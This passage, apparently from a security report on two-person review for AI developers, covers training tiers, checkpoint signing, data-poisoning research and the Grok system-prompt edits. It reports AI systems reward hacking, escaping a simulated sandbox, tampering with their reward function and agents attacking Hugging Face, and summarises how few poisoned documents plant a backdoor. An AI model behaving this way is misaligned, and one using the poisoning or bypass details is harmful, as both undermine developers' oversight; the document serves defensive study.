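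| tj-actions, March 2025 | Moved tags | About a day | A security company's monitoring | Pinning, or protected tags |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | The source repository, through a stolen token | Five days in the repository, 31 hours as the current release | AWS's investigation | Required approval that the token couldn't override |
| Nx, August 2025 | The package registry | About five hours | Users' reports | Trusted publishing and a second approval at the registry |
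| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | The package registry | Days, with a second wave in November | Users and security companies | Trusted publishing and a second approval at the registry |

How long malicious code goes unnoticed affects how quickly a company should adopt new versions of outside software. Dependabot's default delay of three days would have avoided the malicious releases of Nx and Amazon Q, because other people discovered them within that time. It would not have helped with event-stream, Codecov, SolarWinds or XZ Utils, where the malicious code went unnoticed for weeks or months. Companies also can't all rely on waiting, since somebody has to install the release and notice the problem.

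### Would two-party review have prevented them?

Required approval on the source repository would by itself have prevented only one of the ten compromises, SushiSwap, and only if the reviewer had questioned the new wallet address.

Enforced two-party review is less certain to have stopped the attacks on PHP and Amazon Q. Both attackers changed a repository without a second person's approval, so the rule would have been an obstacle. But the PHP attacker might have used two stolen accounts to satisfy it, and the Amazon Q attacker might have had a token that allowed them to bypass it. Preventing either attack would also have required better control of accounts and tokens.

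Defending against the event-stream, SolarWinds, Codecov, tj-actions, Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks required checks on builds, dependencies, downloads or publishing. A company that only added more reviewers would have remained exposed to all six.

The XZ Utils backdoor is the one attack that might have succeeded even with both kinds of control. A patient, trusted maintainer hid harmful code in files that reviewers couldn't read, and might have found a way to disguise the rest of the code.

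SLSA's own list leads to a similar result, since it gives two-person review as the remedy only for SushiSwap. It recommends a better-protected source code system for PHP and relies on the Build track's controls for SolarWinds, Codecov and event-stream.

Required approval may prevent more than a tenth of attacks. These cases became famous because the attacks at least partly succeeded and were discovered. When a reviewer rejects a malicious pull request, there is usually no incident to report.

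Suppose 100 attackers try to add malicious code to repositories that require approval, and ten others attack build systems. If required approval stops 98 of the first group and nothing stops the second, the public may hear of twelve successful attacks, ten of them on build systems. Someone who counted only those twelve would conclude that review was nearly useless, although it stopped 98 of the 110 attempts.

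The sample is probably unrepresentative in other ways too. Most cases involve open-source projects, where outsiders can inspect the history and publish what they find. A private company that catches an employee making an unapproved change may never announce it. Only SushiSwap, event-stream and XZ Utils involved someone the project had trusted with access, so the ten cases provide little evidence about how often insiders attack or how often review deters them. The cases are better evidence of how attackers can get in when the main branch is protected, and an AI developer can test its own pipeline against each route.

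## Bringing training code and research work under review

The weight server only reads model weights, while training jobs both read existing weights and write new ones. A researcher who can start a training job with any code she likes could therefore copy the weights or damage the next model without using the weight server. Two-party review has to cover training code as well, but the way researchers work makes approving every change far more burdensome than it is for a service.

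### How research differs from running a service

Suppose a researcher at the same company is using reinforcement learning to make the model better at programming. The model attempts tasks, a program called a reward function scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. She doesn't know which reward function will work, so she tries 40 in a week. If a colleague spent 15 minutes reviewing each one, he would spend ten hours on code that she mostly throws away.

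Her way of working also leaves him less to review. She runs code from her own branch and types many of the settings on the command line. She does some of the work in a notebook, where she can edit and run pieces of code in any order, so the saved file may not match what ran. Her jobs share a cluster of expensive processors with everyone else's, and nobody wants to leave a reserved slot idle while waiting for an approval.

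Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper, explain that training is often a series of improvised steps that no central configuration records. Because restarting a long run is expensive, many training libraries also let people load new data or code into a job that is already running. What comes out is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training, and it depends on all of these:

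checkpoint = train(code, settings, data, starting checkpoint, changes during the run)

Code review checks only the first input. An independent rebuild can expose a compromised build system, but it is hardly practical for a large model. The company would have to pay for a second training run, and Chaudhuri and colleagues note that training is much harder to reproduce exactly than an ordinary build.

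### Google's exception for machine learning

Google requires review for most code on its clusters, but says human review before deployment doesn't suit a few kinds of work, notably machine-learning code that developers keep revising and high-frequency data analysis. For these, it uses "alternative controls that compensate for human review" instead, but doesn't name them.

One candidate is Google's lighter policy for jobs without access to sensitive data, which may require only auditable code. A researcher could then run unreviewed code where it can do little harm, and leave a record that someone could read later. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe two more candidates, logs of the data each job reads and signatures that tie a model to the account that trained it. They don't present either as a substitute for review, so it remains a guess that Google uses them that way.

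OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) takes a similar position. It requires multi-party approval to merge code into the deployment branch, but says that allowing exceptions with "appropriate compensating controls" is vital in some cases.

A record of what ran can make up for missing review only for some harms. If an unreviewed job damages a model, the company can still find the fault before release. If the job copies the weights to an outside computer, the record only helps investigators afterward. A company can therefore put off reviewing research code, as long as the code can't reach anything worth stealing in the meantime.

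### A research tier and a protected tier

One way to do this is to divide training work into two tiers. Lees and Chuvakin describe a similar arrangement for ordinary software, in which each stage has its own environment and policy, and an image that breaks the policy can't move to the next stage.

| | Research tier | Protected tier |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Trying out ideas | Training a model for release, or any job that touches protected weights |
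| Code | Any branch or notebook | A reviewed revision from a protected branch |
| Container image | Any | An official image, pinned by its hash |
| Settings | Typed by the researcher | A launch configuration that a second person approved |
| Weights it can read | Small or public models | The frontier models its configuration names |
| User data and production systems | No access | Only what its configuration names |
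| Where it can write | The researcher's own storage | Protected storage for checkpoints |

Each tier has its own service identity. The admission check gives the protected identity only to jobs that meet the conditions in the last column. The check can let research jobs start without review because the storage system blocks their access to the frontier weights.

A launch configuration for the protected tier might look like this:

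```
identity:             protected-trainer
image:                trainer, hash 7c1e...
reward functions:     revision 4b90...
starting checkpoint:  hash e215...
training data:        file list, hash 90ad...
learning rate:        0.00001
output:               checkpoints/release-candidate
```

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. The reviewer has to read the whole file, because someone could send the new weights to storage they can read by changing only the output line.

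Research on the frontier model itself is harder to handle, because some questions about a large model can't be answered with a small one, and reviewing all 40 runs would again take ten hours. Two people could instead approve a template that lets the researcher vary a few numbers within set limits. She could then launch all 40 runs without asking again, since her colleague has agreed to the whole range. This is safe only if the settings she can change can't specify a file, program or destination, because any of those could bring in something he never saw.

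A company can also set tiers by a model's capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the strictest security requirements would apply to any workload involving Astra, then an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities, and to all other cyber-related work. OpenAI did this partly to guard against the models themselves, which might attack the systems around them during training. A cheap model with those abilities might therefore need the protected tier even if it is not worth stealing.

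### Promoting one experiment

The researcher's 23rd scoring rule works best on a small model, and she wants to use it to train the next release. Promotion to the protected tier could go like this:

1. She moves the reward function from her notebook into an ordinary file and opens a pull request.
2. Her colleague notices that the function gives full marks whenever the test file reports success, so a model could score well by editing the test. She fixes this, and he approves the final revision.
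3. The build system produces a trainer image from the main branch.
4. She opens a second pull request with the launch configuration, which names that image, and he approves it.
5. The admission check verifies the image and the configuration, then starts the job under the protected identity.
6. The job reads the frontier checkpoint and saves new ones in storage that only this identity can write to.
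7. The release process accepts a checkpoint only if its records lead back to the approved configuration.

The weights from her small experiment stay in the research tier because only she has seen the code that produced them. A reviewer couldn't clear them by inspection. Chaudhuri and colleagues say it is "not humanly possible" to analyse a model's weights and predict what it may do.

Loading an unreviewed checkpoint in the protected tier could also start an unreviewed program there, because some common file formats, including Python's pickle, can run code when a program opens the file. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend replacing pickle with SafeTensors. This prevents the file from running code when it is opened, but the weights may still contain whatever the model learned in unreviewed training.

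Repeating a small experiment with reviewed code takes little time or compute. If a research run took three weeks on half the cluster, the company will be tempted to promote its checkpoint rather than repeat the run. It is better to decide before a large run starts whether anyone might want to release the result, and to put the run in the protected tier if so.

### Where one person could still act alone

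A training run can continue for weeks after passing the admission check. If the researcher can open an interactive shell (a command line inside the running job), she can run unreviewed commands with the job's access to the weights. Engineers have good reasons to want shells, such as finding out why a run has stalled. The protected tier can offer reviewed diagnostic tools instead, and require a second person to authorise a shell when those aren't enough. After someone uses a shell, the company should treat later checkpoints from that run as unreviewed until somebody has examined the recorded commands.

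Someone could also bypass review by tampering with checkpoints. A long training job saves them regularly and resumes from the latest one after a hardware failure, so anyone who can write to the checkpoint storage could replace that file and wait for a restart. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that an insider could "surgically overwrite" some of the weights, and no reviewer would see a readable comparison of old and new. The storage should block overwrites of existing checkpoints, and the trainer should sign each one and check the signature before resuming.

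Signing every checkpoint takes time. At two gigabytes a second, one machine would need nearly 17 minutes to hash a two-terabyte checkpoint, although several machines could share the work. Because of such delays, checkpoint signing was off by default in the signing library that Chaudhuri and colleagues describe, but they still preferred signing all checkpoints for long jobs on shared clusters.

Reward code can change during a run too. Some trainers might fetch reward functions by name from a shared folder so that teams can correct them without stopping the job. One person could then edit a function after the review and change what the model learns. If the launch configuration specifies an exact revision of the reward code, the trainer can reject any other version. Correcting a reward function then requires a new approval and a restart from the last good checkpoint, which is slower but leaves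 a record of which version produced which weights.

Administrators of the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, are the hardest people to constrain. An administrator might be able to start a job under the protected identity without the admission check, or log in to a machine and read the weights from its memory. The company can keep the scheduler's settings in a protected repository, use a separate system to issue identities, and give administrators only temporary access to machines, with a second person's approval. Someone still has to maintain those controls, so a small group will keep more power than two-party review is meant to allow.

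### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had seriously damaged the company's large language model. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the company responded by confirming it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with its work. ByteDance then sued him, and by late November a district court in Beijing had accepted the case.

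TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports the company's claim that the intern, unhappy with how it allocated resources, tampered with the code of an internal model training project in June and July. ByteDance said this disrupted research in its commercialisation technology team but didn't affect official projects or other business. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

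These are one side's allegations, and it is unclear whether the court has ruled on them. ByteDance declined to comment on the lawsuit, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). The accused was evidently a capable researcher. Yicai Global's *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance Wins Global AI Paper Award* reports that a paper of which he was first author, published by a ByteDance department with Peking University, won an award that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

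The reported claims don't include how the altered code reached the training jobs, so it's unclear whether required approval would have stopped it. A second person might have noticed the change if he made it in a shared repository, but a rule about merging wouldn't have mattered if he could change running jobs directly.

The two tiers wouldn't prevent this kind of sabotage either, because the alleged target was research work, and keeping the frontier weights out of the research tier doesn't protect researchers' experiments from their colleagues. Researchers in that tier should have separate storage and no permission to alter each other's jobs. Changes to shared libraries should also require approval, even if changes to individual experiments don't, since one bad line could ruin weeks of work for several teams.

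### What a signed model shows about its training

Signatures can carry some of the evidence of review from code to models. OpenSSF's standard for signing models is called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program lists a cryptographic hash for every file in the model, including the weights and configuration files, and signs the whole list. The program can use an ordinary key or a Sigstore identity. A recipient checks the signature and the hashes, so changing a single weight makes verification fail. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's NGC and Google's Kaggle, two sites that distribute models, have integrated the standard.

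OMS protects the files from the moment of signing. If an administrator edited the checkpoint before then, the signature is still valid. The signature also doesn't show which code or data produced the weights, or whether anyone reviewed them. In June 2025, Maruseac and colleagues wrote that they were working with an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, to add information such as the sources of the training data and the hardware used. The coalition's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), approved that September, aims at tamper-proof records of this kind.

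If the researcher signs the checkpoint with her own key, a verifier learns only that she vouches for it. A signature from the protected trainer's identity is better evidence, because only jobs that passed the admission check should have that identity. In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that Google was adopting signed records in SLSA's format that tie each model to the service account that trained it. These records would let Google detect an insider who replaced the weights after the job signed them. But someone with a shell inside the training job might be able to change the weights before then.

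To connect a checkpoint to reviewed code, the company needs provenance for the training run itself, with a record of every input in the launch configuration. Under SLSA's higher build levels, the person who starts the job must not control the program that writes this record. Chaudhuri and colleagues find this particularly hard for training, because the jobs are long, use a lot of resources and are difficult to isolate. They describe three ways to collect the information:

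| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in the training libraries | The code that loads data and saves checkpoints records each file | It misses files that a job reads or writes some other way |
| Searching infrastructure logs | The company works out each job's inputs from records of file access | Matching low-level records to particular models is hard |
| A sandbox with a declared list | The sandbox blocks any file that isn't on the list and records the rest | Every team has to run its jobs this way |

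Only the sandbox stops an undeclared input, though the other two methods could reveal it afterwards. The sandbox suits the protected tier because few jobs run there and each already has an approved list of inputs in its launch configuration. Logs are probably enough for the research tier.

Provenance also has to cover earlier training runs. The researcher's job starts from an existing frontier checkpoint, which came from a run with its own code and data. If the company trained that checkpoint before it introduced the controls, reviewing her reward function doesn't cover the earlier training. Retraining from scratch would rarely be worth the cost, but the record should show where reviewed training began.

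### What AI developers have disclosed

Developers have published more about isolating and monitoring their training systems than about who approves the code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed account of reviewing training material. It covers reinforcement learning environments, which combine tasks for the model with a way of scoring its attempts.

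By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. An automated review flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. Misconfigurations had also caused some training runs to use the model's written reasoning. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It introduced a common specification for environments and rewards, rebuilt the review process and required new certification for every environment it had fixed. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Anthropic doesn't say whether the certifier has to be someone other than the environment's owner, so it's unclear whether this counts as two-party review.

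Anthropic admits that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer. This part of the account is probably reliable, because a company has little reason to invent such a failure.

For code, the same statement mentions automated review of infrastructure changes before they merge, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists pull request monitoring among the company's safeguards. Either measure could catch a harmful change to training code, but neither is evidence that a second person must approve changes to that code.

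OpenAI tightened controls on its research clusters after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It paused jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It now requires stronger isolation for code that models write and has reduced standing privileges. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back a large reinforcement learning run until its training environment met new requirements, and restarted it on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold in September.

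Neither OpenAI statement mentions a second person approving training code or launch configurations. The 2024 rule about merging to the deployment branch may still apply, but it might not cover code that researchers run from their own branches.

All of these are the companies' own descriptions, and outside checks have looked at other questions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined one part of Anthropic's February risk report with access to some non-public material. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated R&D was very low. The review doesn't confirm or contradict Anthropic's controls on training code, but it's a reason not to treat a published safety argument as verified.

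### Research speed against protection

The case for exempting researchers from review rests partly on Google's exception. Google has enforced review more widely than most companies and had good reason to include machine learning, but it decided that prior review didn't suit iterative work. OpenAI says its new security standards have "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models being monitored. But the expense and delays come from isolation and monitoring, and OpenAI doesn't say how much a second approval would add.

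Skipping review can also waste training time. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on one model after finding that it had learned to earn rewards by trickery. The company later tested the effect of leaving flawed environments in place by training a model on 80 real ones with exploitable scoring. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated company systems and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training, and several public models, didn't misbehave as much.

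This is good evidence that flawed reward code can do serious damage without a malicious insider, but weaker evidence for requiring human approval. Anthropic chose the 80 environments because they were flawed, so a typical mix would presumably do less harm. Its automated monitors also caught problems that human reviewers then let through. Requiring a second person's approval does, however, prevent anyone from putting a harmful reward function into a release run alone.

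Requiring approval for release runs adds little work or delay. If one experiment in 40 goes forward, the researcher's colleague reviews one change instead of 40 and can spend two hours on it, which is a short wait before a run that will occupy the cluster for weeks.

Review delays matter more once the run has started. If 10,000 processors cost $2 an hour each, every hour spent waiting for someone to approve an urgent fix costs $20,000. A company that enforces two-party review during training therefore needs a reviewer on call, including at night, or researchers will ask for a permanent exemption. It is least clear whether review is worth the delay for daily experiments on frontier weights. Approved templates could remove much of the waiting, but only for experiments that fit a template.

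## Reviewing training data that no one can read in full

The launch configuration for a release run identifies its training data by a single hash. The researcher's colleague can approve that line, but he can't read all the data it refers to. Reading a billion documents at one a minute, 2,000 hours a year, would take him about 8,300 years.

Code review works because most changes are small and an engineer can often predict what a change will do by reading it. A dataset update may replace millions of documents at once, and reading a document doesn't reliably show how training on it will change the model.

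### How few documents it takes

Someone who can add documents to the training data may be able to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. Researchers used to measure this kind of attack, called poisoning, as a share of the data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that poisoning 0.1% of the data used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, was enough for three of four attacks to survive the later stages. In a dataset of a billion documents, 0.1% is a million documents, which an attacker would struggle to add unnoticed.

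An October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally got more text, up to 260 billion tokens, or word fragments. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's data to make it produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

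The study didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages. Anthropic cautioned that gibberish is easier to induce than vulnerable code or disregard for safety rules, and that the pattern might not hold for larger models.

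Nobody appears to have repeated the pretraining experiment at the same scale, but later studies have tested parts of the claim. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous behaviour: an AI agent issues a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. The behaviour survived clean post-training. A four-billion-parameter model trained with 2,500 poisoned documents issued the command on only 1.4% of test prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With 200 times as much poisoned data, it did so on 20%. These were single runs, but they suggest that 250 documents would not reliably plant this behaviour.

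A more direct objection is that the share of poisoned examples may matter more than their number in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific dataset. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered more there too. But Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that the share mattered more for a hidden preference spread thinly across many examples. With 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, the attack worked about as well as with 4,000 out of 10,000. Both results may be right, since the first attack teaches an explicit response to a trigger and the second a faint general tendency.

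The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor after post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models kept less of a planted preference between rival companies. In the largest model tested, the shift towards the favoured company fell from 19 percentage points to 2.6 after fine-tuning. A company therefore shouldn't treat 250 as a universal threshold, but it should assume that a tiny fraction of its data could do harm.

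### Why checking a sample fails

The formula for an auditor's sample of code changes applies to documents too. If 250 of a billion are bad, a random check of 10,000 finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 250/1,000,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.25%

To have a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 11.9 million documents, which would take one person roughly a century of work at a document a minute.

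The reader would also have to recognise the poisoned document. The gibberish that Souly and colleagues used is easy to spot, but the most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments was ordinary technical prose, such as a note describing a routine infrastructure fix.

Software can screen every document. Suppose a filter catches all 250 bad documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags about a million documents, of which one in 4,000 is bad. That is too many to review, but the company could delete them all and lose only a thousandth of its data. Missed documents are the bigger problem. If an attacker plants 2,500 bad documents and the filter catches 90% of them, 250 remain.

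Approval therefore has to attach to something smaller than the data.

### What two people can approve

Three parts of the process are small enough for a person to review. The first is the pipeline code that collects, cleans and combines the documents. The second is a recipe listing the sources, the filter settings and the mixture weights, which set how often training draws on each source. The third is a manifest, which lists every data file with its cryptographic hash.

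| Approved item | What the reviewer sees | What one person could do if it weren't reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline code | A comparison of old and new lines | Insert documents after the filters have run |
| Recipe | A short file | Add a website they control, loosen a filter or make training repeat a small file many times |
| Manifest | A hash and a summary of what changed | Replace files after the pipeline has finished |

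For the researcher's release run, the manifest might look like this:

```
dataset:         release-mix, version 41
recipe:          revision 2fd6...
pipeline:        revision 51c0...
raw snapshot:    hash c733...
file 000001:     hash 1b8e...
file 000002:     hash e40a...
...
file 100000:     hash 77d2...
```

Each file holds 10,000 documents. The launch configuration contains the hash of the whole list, so this single value covers every document.

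No one should be able to write the manifest by hand. Otherwise the researcher could add 250 documents to a file, calculate the new hashes and ask her colleague to approve them, and he would see only one meaningless string replacing another. The company should accept a manifest only if the official pipeline signed it after running reviewed code on a stored snapshot of the raw data. If the pipeline gives the same output every time, a second system can rerun it and compare the hashes, which takes far less compute than repeating a training run.

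The pipeline can also give the reviewer a summary of what changed since the last version, such as how many documents each source gained and how many each filter rejected. The reviewer would probably question a source that usually adds 10,000 documents and suddenly adds 400,000, but wouldn't notice an extra 250.

### How a training job verifies the manifest

1. The trainer hashes the manifest and compares the result with the approved launch configuration.
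2. It copies each data file to storage that only the training job can write to.
3. It hashes the copy and compares the result with the manifest.
4. It stops if a file is missing or altered, and ignores any file that isn't on the list.
5. It takes the mixture weights from the approved recipe, then records the manifest's hash with every checkpoint.

The trainer has to hash its own copy. If it checked the original in shared storage and read it again later, someone could replace the file in between.

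Stopping a release run when a file's hash doesn't match is safer than skipping the file. If the run skipped it, one person could remove training data by corrupting it, including the examples that teach the model to refuse dangerous requests. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, advise people who download public image collections to discard any image whose hash doesn't match, which makes sense when the images come from many websites that the downloader doesn't control.

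Publishing hashes helps only if software checks them. Carlini and colleagues found that, for each of two collections of face photographs published with hashes, only one of the six most popular download scripts could verify the hashes.

### Data that keeps changing

Many public datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at those addresses changes. Carlini and colleagues found that of 3.3 million images one such dataset listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. If a manifest relied on hashes of live web pages, much of the data would soon fail the check. The company should instead store a copy of the data and hash the copy.

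If a crawler refreshes the copy every week, each refresh produces a new manifest, and training jobs keep using the old one until two people approve the new one. Reviewers could instead give standing approval to whatever the recipe produces, but then outsiders would choose the contents without further review, as when a company lets Dependabot merge updates automatically. That may be acceptable for small experiments, but a release run should use a fixed snapshot.

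A delay before approval also gives other people time to remove bad material. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could predict when Wikipedia's regular archive would copy an article, and could make a malicious edit just beforehand. The archive would keep the edit even if volunteers soon reverted it. The researchers estimated that this could poison 6.5% of the English Wikipedia's articles, ignoring other defences. If the archive waited a day and applied trusted moderators' corrections before finalising each copy, it would catch about 90% of the edits that volunteers eventually revert, compared with 50% if it waited five minutes.

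### Data from vendors, raters and other models

A vendor can sign a manifest for each delivery. The signature shows that nobody altered the files in transit, but not who at the vendor could change them beforehand. Souly and colleagues note the less-studied risk that attackers could infiltrate the outside contractors who supply fine-tuning data. The company can ask the vendor to require two people's approval for each delivery, but it would have to rely on an audit or the vendor's word that this happens.

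Human raters compare a model's answers, and training then favours the kind they prefer. Each judgement is small enough for a second person to review. The company can give the same comparison to two raters who don't know each other's answers and send disagreements to a third. It should also limit how much any one rater contributes. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Rando and Tramèr in which poisoning less than about 5% of such data failed to create a backdoor that worked on every request. If 100 raters contributed equally, five would have to work together to reach 5%. But that figure comes from one kind of attack, so it isn't a safety limit.

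Text written by another model is the hardest to judge by reading. Draganov and colleagues instructed a model to favour the United Kingdom while it wrote short answers to general questions, then removed every answer that seemed to reveal the preference. Other models trained on the remaining answers still learned the preference. The effect survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including an AI judge that had been told exactly how the attack worked and a second model that paraphrased every answer.

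The instruction that caused this was short and written in plain language. A second person reviewing it would have had a much better chance of catching the problem than any filter applied to the output. The recipe for model-written data should therefore include the model's hash and its full instructions, and two people should approve both. This doesn't help if the model already has a hidden preference in its weights.

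Approval also has to cover the whole mixture of datasets. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on 5,000 lists of numbers, written by a model instructed to answer only in German. The requests for those lists all contained the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When they added 100,000 clean lists, from requests that contained a different name or no name, it answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael. The clean lists apparently helped the model connect German with the name. These experiments used small models and artificial data, but they show that screening a dataset by itself can miss an effect that appears only when it is combined with other data. If the researcher adds an already approved dataset to a new mixture, that mixture needs its own approval.

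### What the approval proves

When all the checks pass, the company knows that the model trained on the data two people approved, but that data could still be harmful. If an outsider planted a document on the web before the crawler arrived, the manifest lists it like any other document.

This has probably happened already. An audit reported in DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin propaganda sites, in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use. Two honest reviewers could approve Common Crawl as a source without knowing this. Graf and colleagues estimated how often comments posted on public web pages could reach a training set:

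3.4% of pages accept comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% of those pages pass the filters ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the data. Graf and colleagues simulated the posting and used one public set of filters, so the rate for a private pipeline could differ considerably. They suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, giving less weight to pages that anyone can post on, and comparing snapshots of the same page to find recent additions. Two people can review each of these as a change to the recipe or pipeline.

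Manifests protect better against insiders. Anthropic argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, rather than producing enough of them. An employee who can write to the data storage doesn't have that difficulty unless the trainer rejects files that aren't in an approved manifest.

She might still alter the raw data before the pipeline hashes it. Access logs can help, because they record which account wrote each file and when. A script can compare the log with the crawler's expected activity and report any file that a person wrote directly. It can also check the files that the training job read against the manifest. The storage administrators shouldn't be able to edit the log.

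Testing the finished model adds another check, though a weak one. Draganov and colleagues' audits sometimes detected tampering, but did worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

If the company later learns that a source was poisoned, the manifests show which checkpoints were trained on it. Deleting the documents doesn't remove what those models have learned, so the company has to decide whether to retrain each one, restrict what it can do or withdraw it.

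## Reviewing serving configurations and system prompts

A company controls much of a chatbot's behaviour through settings that the company can change while the chatbot is running, so even a model trained on reviewed code and data can behave in ways that no second person approved.

### Settings outside the weights

The best known of these settings is the system prompt, hidden text the company puts before every conversation to give the model its role and rules.

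| Setting | What it controls | What one edit could do |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model's standing instructions | Make the model ignore certain sources |
| Safety classifier threshold | How suspicious a request must look before a separate program blocks it | Let almost every dangerous request through |
| Routing | Which model answers, and which checks a request passes through first | Send requests to an older model with weaker safeguards |
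| Feature flags | Which parts of the software are switched on | Switch off a safeguard without touching its code |
| Tool permissions | Whether the model can search the web, run code or open files | Give the model internet access |
| Logging | Which conversations the company records | Hide misuse from the people monitoring it |

Engineers often use feature flags for safety. Google turns on new features region by region, starting with internal projects, to catch faults early, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. But changing a flag can also remove something customers rely on. Google Cloud (2025) reported that a configuration change in May 2025 mistakenly disabled a feature flag, causing problems that lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

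Companies keep these settings outside the code so that staff can change them without a new release. Grepture's *How to Version and Manage LLM Prompts Server-Side*, a vendor's guide, describes a typical arrangement in which staff edit and publish a prompt in a web dashboard, and the application fetches the new text when it next handles a request. The dashboard keeps old versions, but keeping them doesn't ensure that anyone approves the new one.

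An admission check like Google's on Borg can miss such a change too, because a server may fetch a new prompt from a database weeks after it starts.

Staff also sometimes need to change a prompt quickly. In February 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok named Donald Trump when users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. xAI soon added an instruction that stopped Grok from answering such questions, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Within days, someone used the same quick process to make a change that xAI had to disown.

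### Two changes to Grok's prompt

Around 23 February 2025, users of the social network X noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt instructing it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, which Musk owns, confirmed the change and said the company had reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin blamed an employee who thought the line would help and had pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved.

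Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, publicly asked whether people could change Grok's prompt without review, according to VentureBeat. The answer is still unclear, because Babuschkin's words suggest that nobody had to approve the line, whereas The Decoder reported that reviewers missed it before a larger update went live. xAI needed an enforced approval rule if nobody had to approve the line, or a way to make a one-line prompt change stand out in a large update if reviewers overlooked it.

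Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users see the prompts. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt told Grok never to display it. Users found the line, but only after it had begun to affect answers.

The second change came on 14 May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. Grok began inserting comments about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects, including one about business software. The next day xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. In the statement, which VentureBeat published in full, xAI admitted that its "existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident".

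xAI therefore had a review process by May, and somebody got around it. The company didn't name the person or explain how they did it. They might have used an exemption, edited the running prompt directly or found a fault in the process, and each would need a different remedy.

The exact instruction is also uncertain. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* quotes a version that Grok gave users, which told it to treat the genocide claim as real and bring it up even when the question was unrelated. AI Futures Project cautions that Grok may have made this text up, and notes a suggestion that the instruction came through a connected tool rather than the prompt.

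### What xAI delivered and what publication can show

xAI promised three things after the May incident. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

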